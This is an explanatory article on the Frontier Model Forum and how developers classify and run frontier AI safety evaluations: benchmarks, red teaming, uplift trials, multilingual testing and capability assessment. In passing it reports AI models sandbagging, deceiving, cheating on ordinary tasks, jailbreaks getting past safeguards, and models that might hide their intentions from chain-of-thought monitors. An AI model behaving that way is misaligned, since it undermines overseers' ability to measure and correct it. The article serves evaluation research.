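# Shared Terms and Best Practices for Frontier AI Evaluations: The Frontier Model Forum and Industry Self-Governance

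## The Frontier Model Forum and the problem it set out to solve

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit through which six developers of advanced AI models work out common practices for safety and security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Much of what it publishes concerns safety evaluations, which are tests of whether a new model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Companies started running these tests before they had agreed on methods or terminology.

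### Frontier models and the systems around them

The Forum defines frontier models relative to other models, but its definition has changed. In the founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the four companies defined them as large machine-learning models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this includes only models that surpass every existing one. The looser definition that now governs membership, on the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, includes any general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide deployment for at least twelve months, on either conventional benchmarks (standardised, repeatable tests) or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

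Suppose model A came into wide use in January 2025 and a stronger model B in October 2025. If model C appears in March 2026 and is more capable than A but less capable than B, it still counts as a frontier model, because B has been in wide use for less than a year. In October 2026, C stops counting as one. The Forum chose the wider definition so that more companies could contribute to its work.

Legislators have preferred a fixed threshold for the computation used to train a model. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), EU law sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in training, and the laws of California and New York set it at 10^26. Such a threshold is easy to apply, but two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ a good deal in what they can do.

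Developers test for dangerous capabilities because general training can produce them without anyone adding them individually. Training a general-purpose model to write and understand code, for example, also makes it better at finding security holes, which helps both engineers who patch them and criminals who exploit them. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee that Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a benchmark of how well an AI agent finds and exploits software vulnerabilities on its own. He also said that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used AI agents in their operations.

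One reason to test a model before release is that some releases cannot be undone. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists the reversibility of a release among the factors that affect when to test.

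The public seldom uses the bare model. A system is the model plus whatever the developer has built around it: standing instructions, input and output filters, monitoring, and tools such as web search. A bare model might give an answer about growing a pathogen that the finished product would block. The additions can also make the model more capable, since a model with internet access may complete tasks it would fail without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief published in July 2024, therefore recommends evaluating both the model and the system. Comparing the two results gives some idea of how effective the safeguards are, and testing the whole system shows more accurately how the product behaves.

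### The basic vocabulary

An example is the easiest way to see how the Forum's main terms fit together. A developer fears that its next model could help someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon.

The developer starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. Here the threat is a novice with ordinary equipment who uses the public chat product. Another threat model might involve a thief who has stolen the model's weights but lacks the computing power or data to train it much further, and that would call for different tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024, advises evaluators to work from a specific threat model and warns against assuming an adversary with unlimited resources.

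A safety evaluation is a structured test of a capability or behaviour that bears on safety. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. A high score would worry the developer, but it would not establish whether a novice could use the model to do harm. The Forum uses the term "capability assessment" for that broader judgement, which combines a set of evaluations with the analysis used to decide whether the model has the dangerous capability in question.

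Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. It matters because a low score does not always mean low ability. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a virology test even if it could answer the questions, so some developers keep a version with weaker refusals only for testing. They may also vary the prompts, supply tools, give the model more computation to reason with, or train it further on the task. How much elicitation to do depends on the threat model, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve.

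A safeguard is a measure that keeps a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it. Examples include training a model to refuse requests for weapons advice, monitoring that flags users who keep asking, and security that stops outsiders from copying the model's weights.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must do more testing or strengthen safeguards. One example might be the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from November 2024, acknowledges that such thresholds are a proxy for risk. The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as how hard it is to get the materials.

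A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The November 2024 brief breaks a framework into five components: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, mitigating the risks, and governing the process within the company. The most demanding element is the developer's commitment to take appropriate action, such as restricting further development and public deployment, if a model crosses a threshold and the developer has no effective safeguards for that level. According to a June 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks typically focus on a small set of severe and irreversible risks.

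### How the Seoul commitments spread safety frameworks

Safety frameworks began with a few organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Anthropic both set out versions in September 2023. The AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies, turned them into something close to an industry norm. On its opening day, 21 May 2024, the UK government announced that it and the Republic of Korea had secured safety commitments from 16 companies in the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere. The companies agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

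The commitments also required signatories to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a progress update that August, the Frontier Model Forum noted that all its members had signed. In November 2024 the Forum wrote that only a handful of firms had published a framework. By April 2025 it counted twelve.

The UK government's list of signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), had gained further organisations by February 2025, so those figures shouldn't be read as twelve out of sixteen. Still, the rise from a handful to twelve in about five months, with the deadline falling in the middle, suggests that the commitments led more companies to publish. They did much less to make the published documents alike. The Forum found "significant variation" in how companies put their frameworks into practice.

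### Members, money and mandates

The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. In 2023, the founders had a fourth aim of supporting applications of AI to problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. The current mandates omit this aim, and the Forum now focuses on significant risks to public safety, especially CBRN and advanced cyber threats.

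To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also requires members to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, have review processes that can delay or suspend a deployment, support outside evaluations, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum reported that both had to demonstrate a track record of building safety measures into development. Meserole named the same six members in June 2026, and no later change has come to light.

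The Forum's six members make up much of the field, but not all of it. Twelve developers had published frameworks by April 2025, and half of them were not members: Cohere, G42, Magic, NAVER, NVIDIA and xAI. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, although Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. A practice "common to the Forum's members" may therefore be unknown or unwelcome among other developers.

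The Forum is a small organisation funded by its members' fees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Research grants come from the separate AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that the four founding companies set up with philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in a second, in November 2025. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, but the Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Members share information under an agreement they signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (reproducible techniques for getting past safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause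 large-scale harm.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category that covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. An executive director leads it, and an operating board of member representatives oversees it. Four of the six board members listed in the annual report have titles in policy or global affairs. The founders also planned an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's mission page lists only the director and the operating board.

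Trade associations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against doing so. It can be hard to tell what counts as lobbying. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, but in the same testimony he urged policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones. A larger question is whether the Forum can hold its members to anything when they fund and oversee it. Three of the founders seem to want another institution in any case. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they hope to launch a separate standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

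### What the Forum publishes

The Forum's most common product is the issue brief, a short paper on a single topic. For its series on evaluations, Forum staff interview safety experts at the member companies and hold workshops with them, then write down the practices they have in common. Staff also include comments from outside researchers "where possible". The 2024 taxonomy also draws on public literature, and a working group of biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies met every two months to inform the briefs on biology. The Forum describes the contents of its brief on safety frameworks as a "preliminary consensus among member firms", and that description fits the other briefs too. A brief is good evidence of what specialists at these companies agree on, but weaker evidence that a practice works, because practitioners can agree on a practice without having tested it.

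The Forum's technical reports explain in more detail how to do the work. It began the series in April 2025 to examine how companies implement their frameworks. For example, the brief on frameworks recommends that a company describe how it will decide whether a model has reached a threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments* has seven sections on that decision, which cover named benchmarks, ways to check that a low score is not merely the result of the model refusing to answer, and the known weaknesses of each method. The report is a "snapshot of current practices", mainly among the members, and is not binding on them.

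That separates both kinds of paper from a technical standard, which a recognised standards body adopts through a formal procedure and which usually sets requirements precise enough for someone to check compliance. A law goes further because a government can enforce it. The Forum can contribute to either. In September 2025, for instance, it commented on an outline for a testing standard from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Safety frameworks are also distinct from standards, though similar in purpose. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares them with international standards for risk management and finds both overlaps and differences.

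The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports in September 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to September) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue briefs | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Technical reports | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Five of the briefs have "evaluations" in the title. The first brief, published in October 2023, was about what red teaming is (structured testing in which people or programs look for a model's flaws, often by acting as an adversary would). The 2026 briefs cover newer subjects, including the security of AI agents and whether a model's written reasoning can be monitored.

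### The problem in the Forum's own terms

The December 2024 taxonomy puts the difficulty in one line: current evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology".

Early in its work on evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum warned that slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change a score. A model may respond differently to a question about making an explosive device than to one about homemade fireworks, even when the tester wants the same information. Developers may also run and score the same benchmark differently on their own infrastructure.

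Differences in purpose are more likely to mislead, because the score does not show them. Suppose one company reports a score of 30% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and another reports 60%. If the first tested its finished product and the second tested a version without safeguards, the scores measure different things, and the second company's model may be no more dangerous than the first's. The taxonomy's main distinction, between tests before and after safeguards, is meant for this case.

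The names of the safety frameworks show how terminology varies. The twelve that the Forum counted in 2025 included a Responsible Scaling Policy, a Preparedness Framework, an AGI Readiness Framework and a Frontier AI Risk Assessment, which are all roughly the same kind of document. The Forum's own usage has changed too. Its 2024 brief, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, appears in its later annual report without the word "Safety", and it now prefers the term "frontier AI framework".

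When the Frontier Model Forum introduced its technical reports, it argued that more uniform practice would clarify what counts as adequate safety and allow "meaningful comparisons" between different companies' assurances. In its taxonomy, the Forum called a common understanding of evaluations a first step and promised further briefs "soon" on how deeply and how often to test. By September 2026, no brief on the Forum's list had either subject in its title, although *Frontier Capability Assessments* does discuss timing.

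## How the Forum classifies safety evaluations

On 20 December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published two taxonomies of safety evaluations, a general one and one for biology. The general taxonomy covers tests that developers run before a release and sorts them by method (how the evaluator runs the test) and objective (what the evaluator wants to find out).

### Three methods

In a benchmark, evaluators give every model the same questions or tasks, so the scores can show how models differ and change over time. Most benchmarks run automatically, though people grade the answers in some.

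In red teaming, testers change their approach as they learn what works. Human experts do most of it, although some companies also use automated methods. Red teams are good at finding risks that no one had thought to test for. The developer can then write a benchmark to measure how common the problem is and whether a fix has worked.

A controlled trial measures people's performance instead of the model's. Researchers divide participants into two groups, give one group access to the model, and compare how well each group does at a task.

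Red teaming has been the hardest of these to define. The Frontier Model Forum's October 2023 brief, *What is red teaming?*, defined it as a structured process for finding "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats", and included flaws in data, infrastructure and applications as well as in a model's answers. The four company cases in the brief have little in common. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to probe GPT-4. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts. Microsoft used its own staff, first on GPT-4 and then on Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on it. Google DeepMind had one language model write questions for another, called Gopher, and used an automatic scorer to find about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies.

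A label that fits both long sessions with biologists and half a million machine-written questions tells a reader little about what a company did. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), scholars made a similar complaint about the 2023 US executive order on AI. They called its description of red teaming "strikingly vague" and quoted the Forum's own remark that the term lacked a clear definition. The Forum nevertheless borrowed the order's wording for its 2024 taxonomy, where red teaming may refer to "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". (Its footnote gives the order's number as 14410. The correct number is 14110.)

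### Three objectives

A maximal capability evaluation tests the most a model can do, and a safeguard evaluation tests what harmful capability remains available once safeguards are in place. The Forum sets out the differences in a table, which comes to this:

| | Maximal capability evaluation | Safeguard evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Understand the upper bound of the model's risk and identify the safeguards it needs | Guide decisions about governance and deployment, and show whether the model needs more safeguards |
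| Timing | When the model performs best, generally after instruction fine-tuning and before safeguards | After fine-tuning and safeguards, and again after a change to the data mix or safeguards, further fine-tuning, a new tool, or integration into a larger system |
| Tools | Everything available, including fine-tuning, prompt engineering and scaffolding that fits the threat model; people are more likely to take part | Mainly prompt engineering |

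Instruction fine-tuning trains a model to follow requests. Prompt engineering means finding inputs that get a better or less guarded answer, and scaffolding is software around the model that helps it plan or use tools.

The Forum also divides safeguard evaluations by scope. A domain-specific evaluation might test whether a model still gives out information useful for creating a novel pathogen. A domain-agnostic one tests for general weaknesses, such as a jailbreak that gets past every safeguard regardless of the subject. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum has since proposed a scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are.

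The table has no column for the remaining objective, the uplift study, which estimates how much better people perform a risky task with the model than without it. In the Forum's example, two groups attempt steps of a protocol needed to synthesise a pathogen, one with a frontier model and the other with only web search. The difference between the groups' performance gives an indication of the marginal risk, which is the risk that the model adds.

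### One model through the categories

The developer of a hypothetical model called Heron worries that a novice could use the public product to make a biological weapon. The figures that follow are invented.

The developer first tests a version of Heron that follows instructions but has no safeguards. On a benchmark of difficult virology questions, with web search and plenty of computation for reasoning, it gets 60% right. Three virologists then red-team it for two weeks, trying to get the most useful help they can. They find that Heron is good at diagnosing failed experiments but poor at planning new ones. Both exercises are maximal capability evaluations, and the developer concludes from them that Heron needs safeguards.

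After training Heron to refuse dangerous requests and adding a filter, the developer runs the benchmark again, this time as a domain-specific safeguard evaluation. The system now answers 4% of the questions correctly, down from 60%. The drop shows that the safeguards stop direct questions, but Heron may know as much virology as before. A second red team therefore looks for a jailbreak that works on any subject, which makes its work domain-agnostic. The team finds one, and the developer fixes the weakness and tests again.

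For the uplift study, the developer asks 60 novices to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills. Half have Heron and half have only web search. Twelve of the 30 with Heron succeed, compared with nine of the 30 without it, a difference of ten percentage points. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 points worse to 34 points better, so the trial doesn't demonstrate uplift or rule out a large amount of it.

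The developer then weighs all these results in a capability assessment. The Frontier Model Forum has described three common approaches to this: comparison with an earlier model, tests of particular obstacles, and simulated attacks. If Heron later gains a new tool, the developer runs the safeguard evaluations again.

### The biology taxonomy

The companion taxonomy keeps the three methods but sorts tests by domain instead of objective. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four domains:

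- Scientific knowledge covers general facts and concepts in biology.
- Scientific reasoning covers research skills, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph.
- Hazardous biological knowledge covers what someone would need to know at a particular step in creating a biological threat, including the practical knowledge for putting right a step that has failed.
- Automated processes covers the ability to carry out such steps independently, as opposed to knowing how to do them.

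For hazardous knowledge, the Forum breaks the creation of a threat into six steps: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. The amplify step includes using a model to increase an attack's social impact without changing its physical effects, for instance through a social engineering campaign. The breakdown is useful because a model might help a lot at one step and hardly at all at another, and a single score for "biology" would not show that difference.

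Heron's virology benchmark belongs mostly under hazardous knowledge. Asking Heron to interpret a chart from a published paper would test reasoning, and having it run laboratory design software without help would test automation.

Safeguard evaluations, such as tests of whether a model refuses harmful queries, fit awkwardly into the Forum's classification. The general taxonomy treats them as an objective, but the companion brief published the same day lists them under method, as a kind of benchmark. The Forum also notes that evaluators carry out many biology tests before mitigations are in place, and that some domain tests may count as safeguard evaluations too.

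An appendix lists 18 public documents that describe or mention biology evaluations. The Forum labels twelve as involving benchmarks, six as involving red teaming and six as involving controlled studies; six documents have two labels. One of these six is a 2024 study by RAND, a US research institute. RAND called it a red-team study, and the Forum also classes it as a controlled study. A study can be both if its participants play attackers and only some of them can use the model.

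### Advice on designing a test

The Forum had already published general advice, meant to apply in every risk domain, in its July 2024 brief on best practices.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends involving subject experts from the design of a test through its later improvement. Without them, evaluators may measure a skill that makes little difference to a real attack. Where scientists disagree about a risk, the Forum suggests consulting people with a range of views and openly discussing the main choices, including the baseline for comparison.

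The baseline matters because the Forum distinguishes marginal from absolute risk. If a chatbot and a search engine both return accurate instructions for making an explosive, the chatbot's answer is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little marginal risk. The Forum recommends considering marginal risk in many cases, but thinks absolute risk may matter more for harmful bias, since people may care whether a system is biased regardless of how it compares with the alternatives. In Heron's trial, 40% of novices succeeded, an absolute figure that sounds alarming, but the marginal figure is ten percentage points, which might be due to chance. An uplift study produces the marginal figure directly, while a maximal capability evaluation produces one only if the evaluator adds a comparison with what people could do without the model.

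The advice to test systems as well as models resembles the later distinction between maximal capability and safeguard evaluations, but the two are not the same. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so a model can have safeguards on its own. Tools can also make a system more capable than its underlying model.

Small changes in wording can change a score substantially, so the Forum advises evaluators to phrase each task in several ways, perhaps by generating the variants automatically. The Forum considers wording even more important for harms that depend on culture or context.

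Its final design advice is to test both intended use and adversarial use. Attackers and ordinary users do different things with a model, so each kind of test can reveal harms that the other would miss. The two also need different methods and expertise. The 2024 taxonomy is less helpful on intended use because its examples concern misuse, although its definition of risk includes unintended harm.

### Cases that cross the categories

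The Forum does not consistently separate uplift studies from controlled trials, because the two overlap so much. Its general taxonomy treats uplift as an objective and the controlled trial as the usual method for measuring it. Its biology taxonomy has no category for objectives, so it lists uplift as a method. The Forum follows both usages in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025). It first lists uplift studies alongside red teaming and benchmarks, then asks that public reports state whether the evaluators used a benchmark, a red-team exercise or a controlled trial.

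This does little harm as long as readers treat uplift as a question and the trial as a way to answer it. A bigger problem is that the question overlaps with the other two objectives. If Heron's novices use the model without safeguards, the trial estimates what someone could gain from stolen weights or a reliable jailbreak, whereas a trial of the finished product estimates what a member of the public could gain. Readers therefore need to know which version a developer tested to interpret a report of "no significant uplift."

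Red teaming raises the same problem. In the biology taxonomy, the Forum distinguishes it from benchmarking partly by its emphasis on how well existing safeguards withstand an attacker. But a red team that works on a model with its refusals reduced is mainly measuring ability. The general taxonomy can accommodate this case, with red teaming as the method and maximal capability as the objective. Microsoft's two rounds of red teaming illustrate the difference. In the first, more than 20 specialists explored GPT-4 without any mitigations from Microsoft. In the second, more than 50 tested Bing Chat with mitigations built in, and they still found new risks, although the first round had given them a list to work from.

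Anthropic's exercise is harder to classify because it had only some safeguards in place, and the taxonomy distinguishes only between evaluations before and after safeguards are applied. According to the 2023 brief, the company taught its experts to jailbreak the model, which implies that the model still refused some requests. But the experts used a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement that protected the public product.

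"Pre-safeguard" describes the condition of the model during a test, not when the test takes place. A company can run a pre-safeguard test months after finishing the product by using a test version with weakened refusals, which the Forum calls a "low-refusal model" in its April 2025 report on capability assessments.

What counts as "maximal" depends on the threat model. The April 2025 report describes testers simulating various adversaries, from sophisticated ones who might remove a model's safety restrictions to less skilled ones who rely on common jailbreaks. A test that simulates a less skilled adversary measures the most that such a person could obtain despite the safeguards, which makes it very close to a safeguard evaluation. Two companies could therefore both report a maximal capability evaluation after measuring quite different maximums.

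Tools make it less clear what the evaluator is testing. Suppose Heron can't design proteins but can operate specialised software that does. Heron would fail a design test on its own, yet it might let a novice design proteins with software the novice couldn't run alone. Testing Heron and the software separately could miss this. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that the agents could manage initial interactions with such tools. They concluded that this could lower the expertise a user needs, and they called for targeted testing of agents' design abilities.

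The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, recommends evaluating AI systems and biological tools in combination and testing whether an agent can reproduce a restricted tool's functions from public information. In the general taxonomy, a new tool is a reason to repeat a safeguard evaluation, but the entry for maximal capability evaluations doesn't list new tools as a reason to repeat them. If a tool increases what the model can do, the earlier maximal capability result is also out of date. The April 2025 report acknowledges that a model may fall short on a test with today's tools and succeed on the same test with tools released later.

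A new feature may not need new tests if an adversary could achieve as much by existing methods. The same report gives basic computer use and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as examples.

In its June 2026 brief on agent security, the Frontier Model Forum divides an agent into the model, the system guardrails and architecture, the harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools), and the tools. The Forum made this division for security, but it would also help evaluation reports describe the system in more detail. If Heron's score rises after an update, an evaluator who has recorded all four parts can look for the one that changed.

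### Dispositions and written reasoning

The taxonomy has no clear place for tests of a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. The Forum's definition of a safety evaluation covers behaviours as well as capabilities, but none of the three objectives is specifically about behaviour.

For example, an evaluator can instruct Heron to deceive someone and measure how well it succeeds. This tests a capability, so a maximal capability evaluation is suitable. But pushing Heron as hard as possible toward deception won't show whether it deceives its users when no one has asked it to. To find that out, the evaluator needs ordinary tasks in which deception would be convenient, and has to allow for models that recognise a test. In April 2025 the Forum reported that some developers assess models' ability to deceive and undermine control, but it excluded from its report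 methods for determining a model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend).

Others have given behaviour its own category. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from a company that tests AI models, reports separate results for misuse, safeguard strength, and how agents behave while carrying out a user's tasks. In one behaviour test, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. In a separate safeguard test, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against the same model. A developer could improve either result without changing the other.

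OpenAI, a member of the Forum, also uses methods that go beyond the taxonomy. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed evaluations, which resemble benchmarks; adversarial auditing, which resembles red teaming; and monitoring during training and deployment. Monitoring a deployed model doesn't count as a pre-deployment test because the model is already in use.

The Forum has proposed a kind of test that the 2024 taxonomy lacks. Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or program reading it may notice a plan to cheat or deceive before the model acts on it. The Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) calls for standard evaluations of how clear, coherent and faithful this reasoning is. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. Once such tests exist, the Forum wants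 developers to run them, publish the results where appropriate, and use the scores in design decisions. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

Monitorability tests could count as safeguard evaluations, since monitoring is a safeguard, but the taxonomy defines a safeguard evaluation by the harmful capability that remains, whereas these tests measure how well overseers can see what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* ran a suite of these tests and found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and that reading a model's reasoning worked far better than watching only its actions and final outputs. Most leading reasoning models at the time were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

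According to the Forum, monitoring works best against harms that need complex reasoning, because current models have to write much of that reasoning down. It can miss simpler harms, and advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. Developers can also undermine monitoring by training the reasoning to look good. The Forum fears that publishing models' internal reasoning would pressure companies to tidy it up, so it declines to recommend publication.

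That leaves the public dependent on whatever scores the companies release. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes four indicators for developers to disclose and argues that outsiders should have access to the reasoning. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. One indicator, "uplift", refers to how effective the monitoring is rather than to what a malicious user gains from a model.

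### Testing in other languages

The 2024 taxonomies don't mention language, although a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Telugu. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published in July 2026, addresses this problem. Developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

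The Forum separates language weaknesses from cultural ones. An attacker exploits a language weakness by translating a request, mixing languages in one prompt, or writing in an unusual script. Cultural weaknesses arise because idioms, institutions and local rules affect what counts as harmful. For example, an answer about biological materials may carry little risk in a country that controls access to them, but much more in one that doesn't. The Forum recommends testing for both kinds of weakness, separately and together. Its evidence on culture comes mainly from work on stereotypes and bias, and it acknowledges that the connection to weapons and cyberattacks needs more study.

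The case for testing models in multiple languages is stronger. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise in which government bodies from several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest safeguard, especially outside English. When a language model graded the answers, its grades differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The Forum therefore advises evaluators to validate automated graders separately for each language.

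It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. If Heron gives dangerous help in Japanese, the cause may be the model's refusal training, a filter built mainly for English, or both, and each needs a different fix.

For weapons and cyber risks, the Forum now prefers measuring uplift to checking only whether a model follows its developer's rules. Measuring uplift requires a new baseline in each language. For example, Japanese-speaking novices with Heron should be compared with a group that can search the web in Japanese, since they may find different information without the model than English speakers would. Translating an English test is a poor substitute for writing a new one, because translation can change a question's meaning and miss harms that have no English equivalent. The Forum prefers tests written from scratch by native speakers with expertise in the field,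 but such people are scarce.

The Forum also advises against a single overall score. If Heron refused 99% of dangerous requests in nine languages and 40% in a tenth, its average would be about 93%, but an attacker would use the tenth language. Evaluators should report results by language, type of harm and elicitation method, and show where graders disagreed.

No developer can test thousands of languages in depth, so the Forum suggests three tiers: full testing for a few priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum level of safety for languages with little data. It suggests testing for jailbreaks in more languages, because an attacker can choose a language that hardly any of the product's ordinary users speak.

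## Three ways to judge whether a model is dangerous

In a capability assessment, the developer has to draw conclusions about real attacks from test results. The Frontier Model Forum names three common approaches. Relative capability assessment compares the model with an earlier one, bottleneck assessment tests the model on the steps that usually stop attackers, and threat simulation assessment safely rehearses much of an attack.

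### Comparison with an earlier model

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical Heron builds a smaller, cheaper version called Heron Lite. If Lite scores lower on biology benchmarks than an older model that was safe to release without special safeguards, the developer can infer that Lite is safe too. If Lite is about as capable as Heron, the developer can infer that Heron's safeguards will also make Lite acceptable.

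Both inferences assume that benchmark scores rise and fall with dangerous ability, and that the developer judged the earlier model correctly. The first assumption can fail in several ways. Lite might match the older model on general science but be better at one narrow skill that matters for weapons. It might have a new ability, such as operating a computer, that the benchmarks don't measure. Its score will also be too low if it refuses questions or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). And if both models score nearly 100%, the benchmark can't show which is more capable.

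These errors matter most near a capability threshold. When a model is far below any dangerous level, the Frontier Model Forum accepts modest gains without deeper testing, since even a large measurement error wouldn't put the model close to the threshold. But modest gains can add up over several generations if a developer compares each model only with the one before. Developers may set a score increase or a length of time in advance that triggers fuller testing, which would limit this drift.

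The result also depends on the reference model. Reflection, a developer outside the Forum, used a related kind of comparison in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It rated Beam "Limited" for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks, which means, in part, that Beam doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. If those models are already dangerous, a model rated "Limited" can be dangerous too.

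Relative assessments require the fewest resources of the three because most benchmarks run automatically, and a developer can start with a sample of the questions. They work best for models behind the frontier, because when a model outperforms everything its developer has assessed, there is no more capable model to use as a safe reference.

### Tests of the steps that stop attackers

A complicated attack fails if any necessary step fails. In a bottleneck assessment, experts study past attempts and identify the knowledge or skills that attackers lacked, and the developer tests whether the model supplies them. If novices can't make a weapon because they lack laboratory skills, and Heron can't make up for that, then they still can't make one this way with Heron's help, however good Heron is at the other steps.

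If a model fails at one true bottleneck, that is reassuring about the whole route to harm, but success shows only that the model can overcome that one obstacle. If it overcomes every bottleneck the experts can identify, the Frontier Model Forum suggests adding precautionary safeguards or running further assessments, such as a threat simulation.

The inference assumes that the experts have chosen the right bottleneck. The Forum's example is thinking up novel biological threats, which experts agree is a bottleneck. A model that does badly at this may still help an attacker in ways that no one tested. The inference also assumes that testers get as much out of the model as an attacker would, and that the attacker uses only one model. Someone could take ideas from one model and practical details from another, even if each model would do badly on the assessment alone.

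The developer must also decide how well a model has to perform to count as removing a bottleneck. Developers often set this threshold at the level of human experts. If a novice using the model does much worse than someone with a PhD, they conclude that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that people well below expert level aren't a serious danger.

As models have improved, this test has become less useful for ruling out risk. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and that models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks companies had relied on. A developer can no longer cite such a benchmark as evidence that the obstacle remains, though a high score doesn't show that it has gone.

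Bottleneck assessments cost more than relative ones because they need specialists to identify the obstacles, design the tests and provide human scores for comparison. Many also involve red teaming, and some include controlled trials.

### Simulated attacks

A threat simulation tests a substantial part of an attack from start to finish, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts. Researchers might run a controlled laboratory trial to study misuse by novices. For autonomous cyberattacks, they might put an agent in an isolated network and see whether it can find and exploit a new vulnerability without help.

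The advantage is that no one needs to know which step is the bottleneck. If people with the model do no better than people without it in a realistic exercise, something is still stopping them, even if experts haven't identified it. If they do better, researchers can measure by how much.

This inference requires the exercise to resemble a real attack. A trial may overstate the danger because researchers give participants a goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which an attacker would have to come up with. It may also understate the danger if the participants are less skilled with AI than a determined attacker. The METR post concluded that no one yet knows which error is larger.

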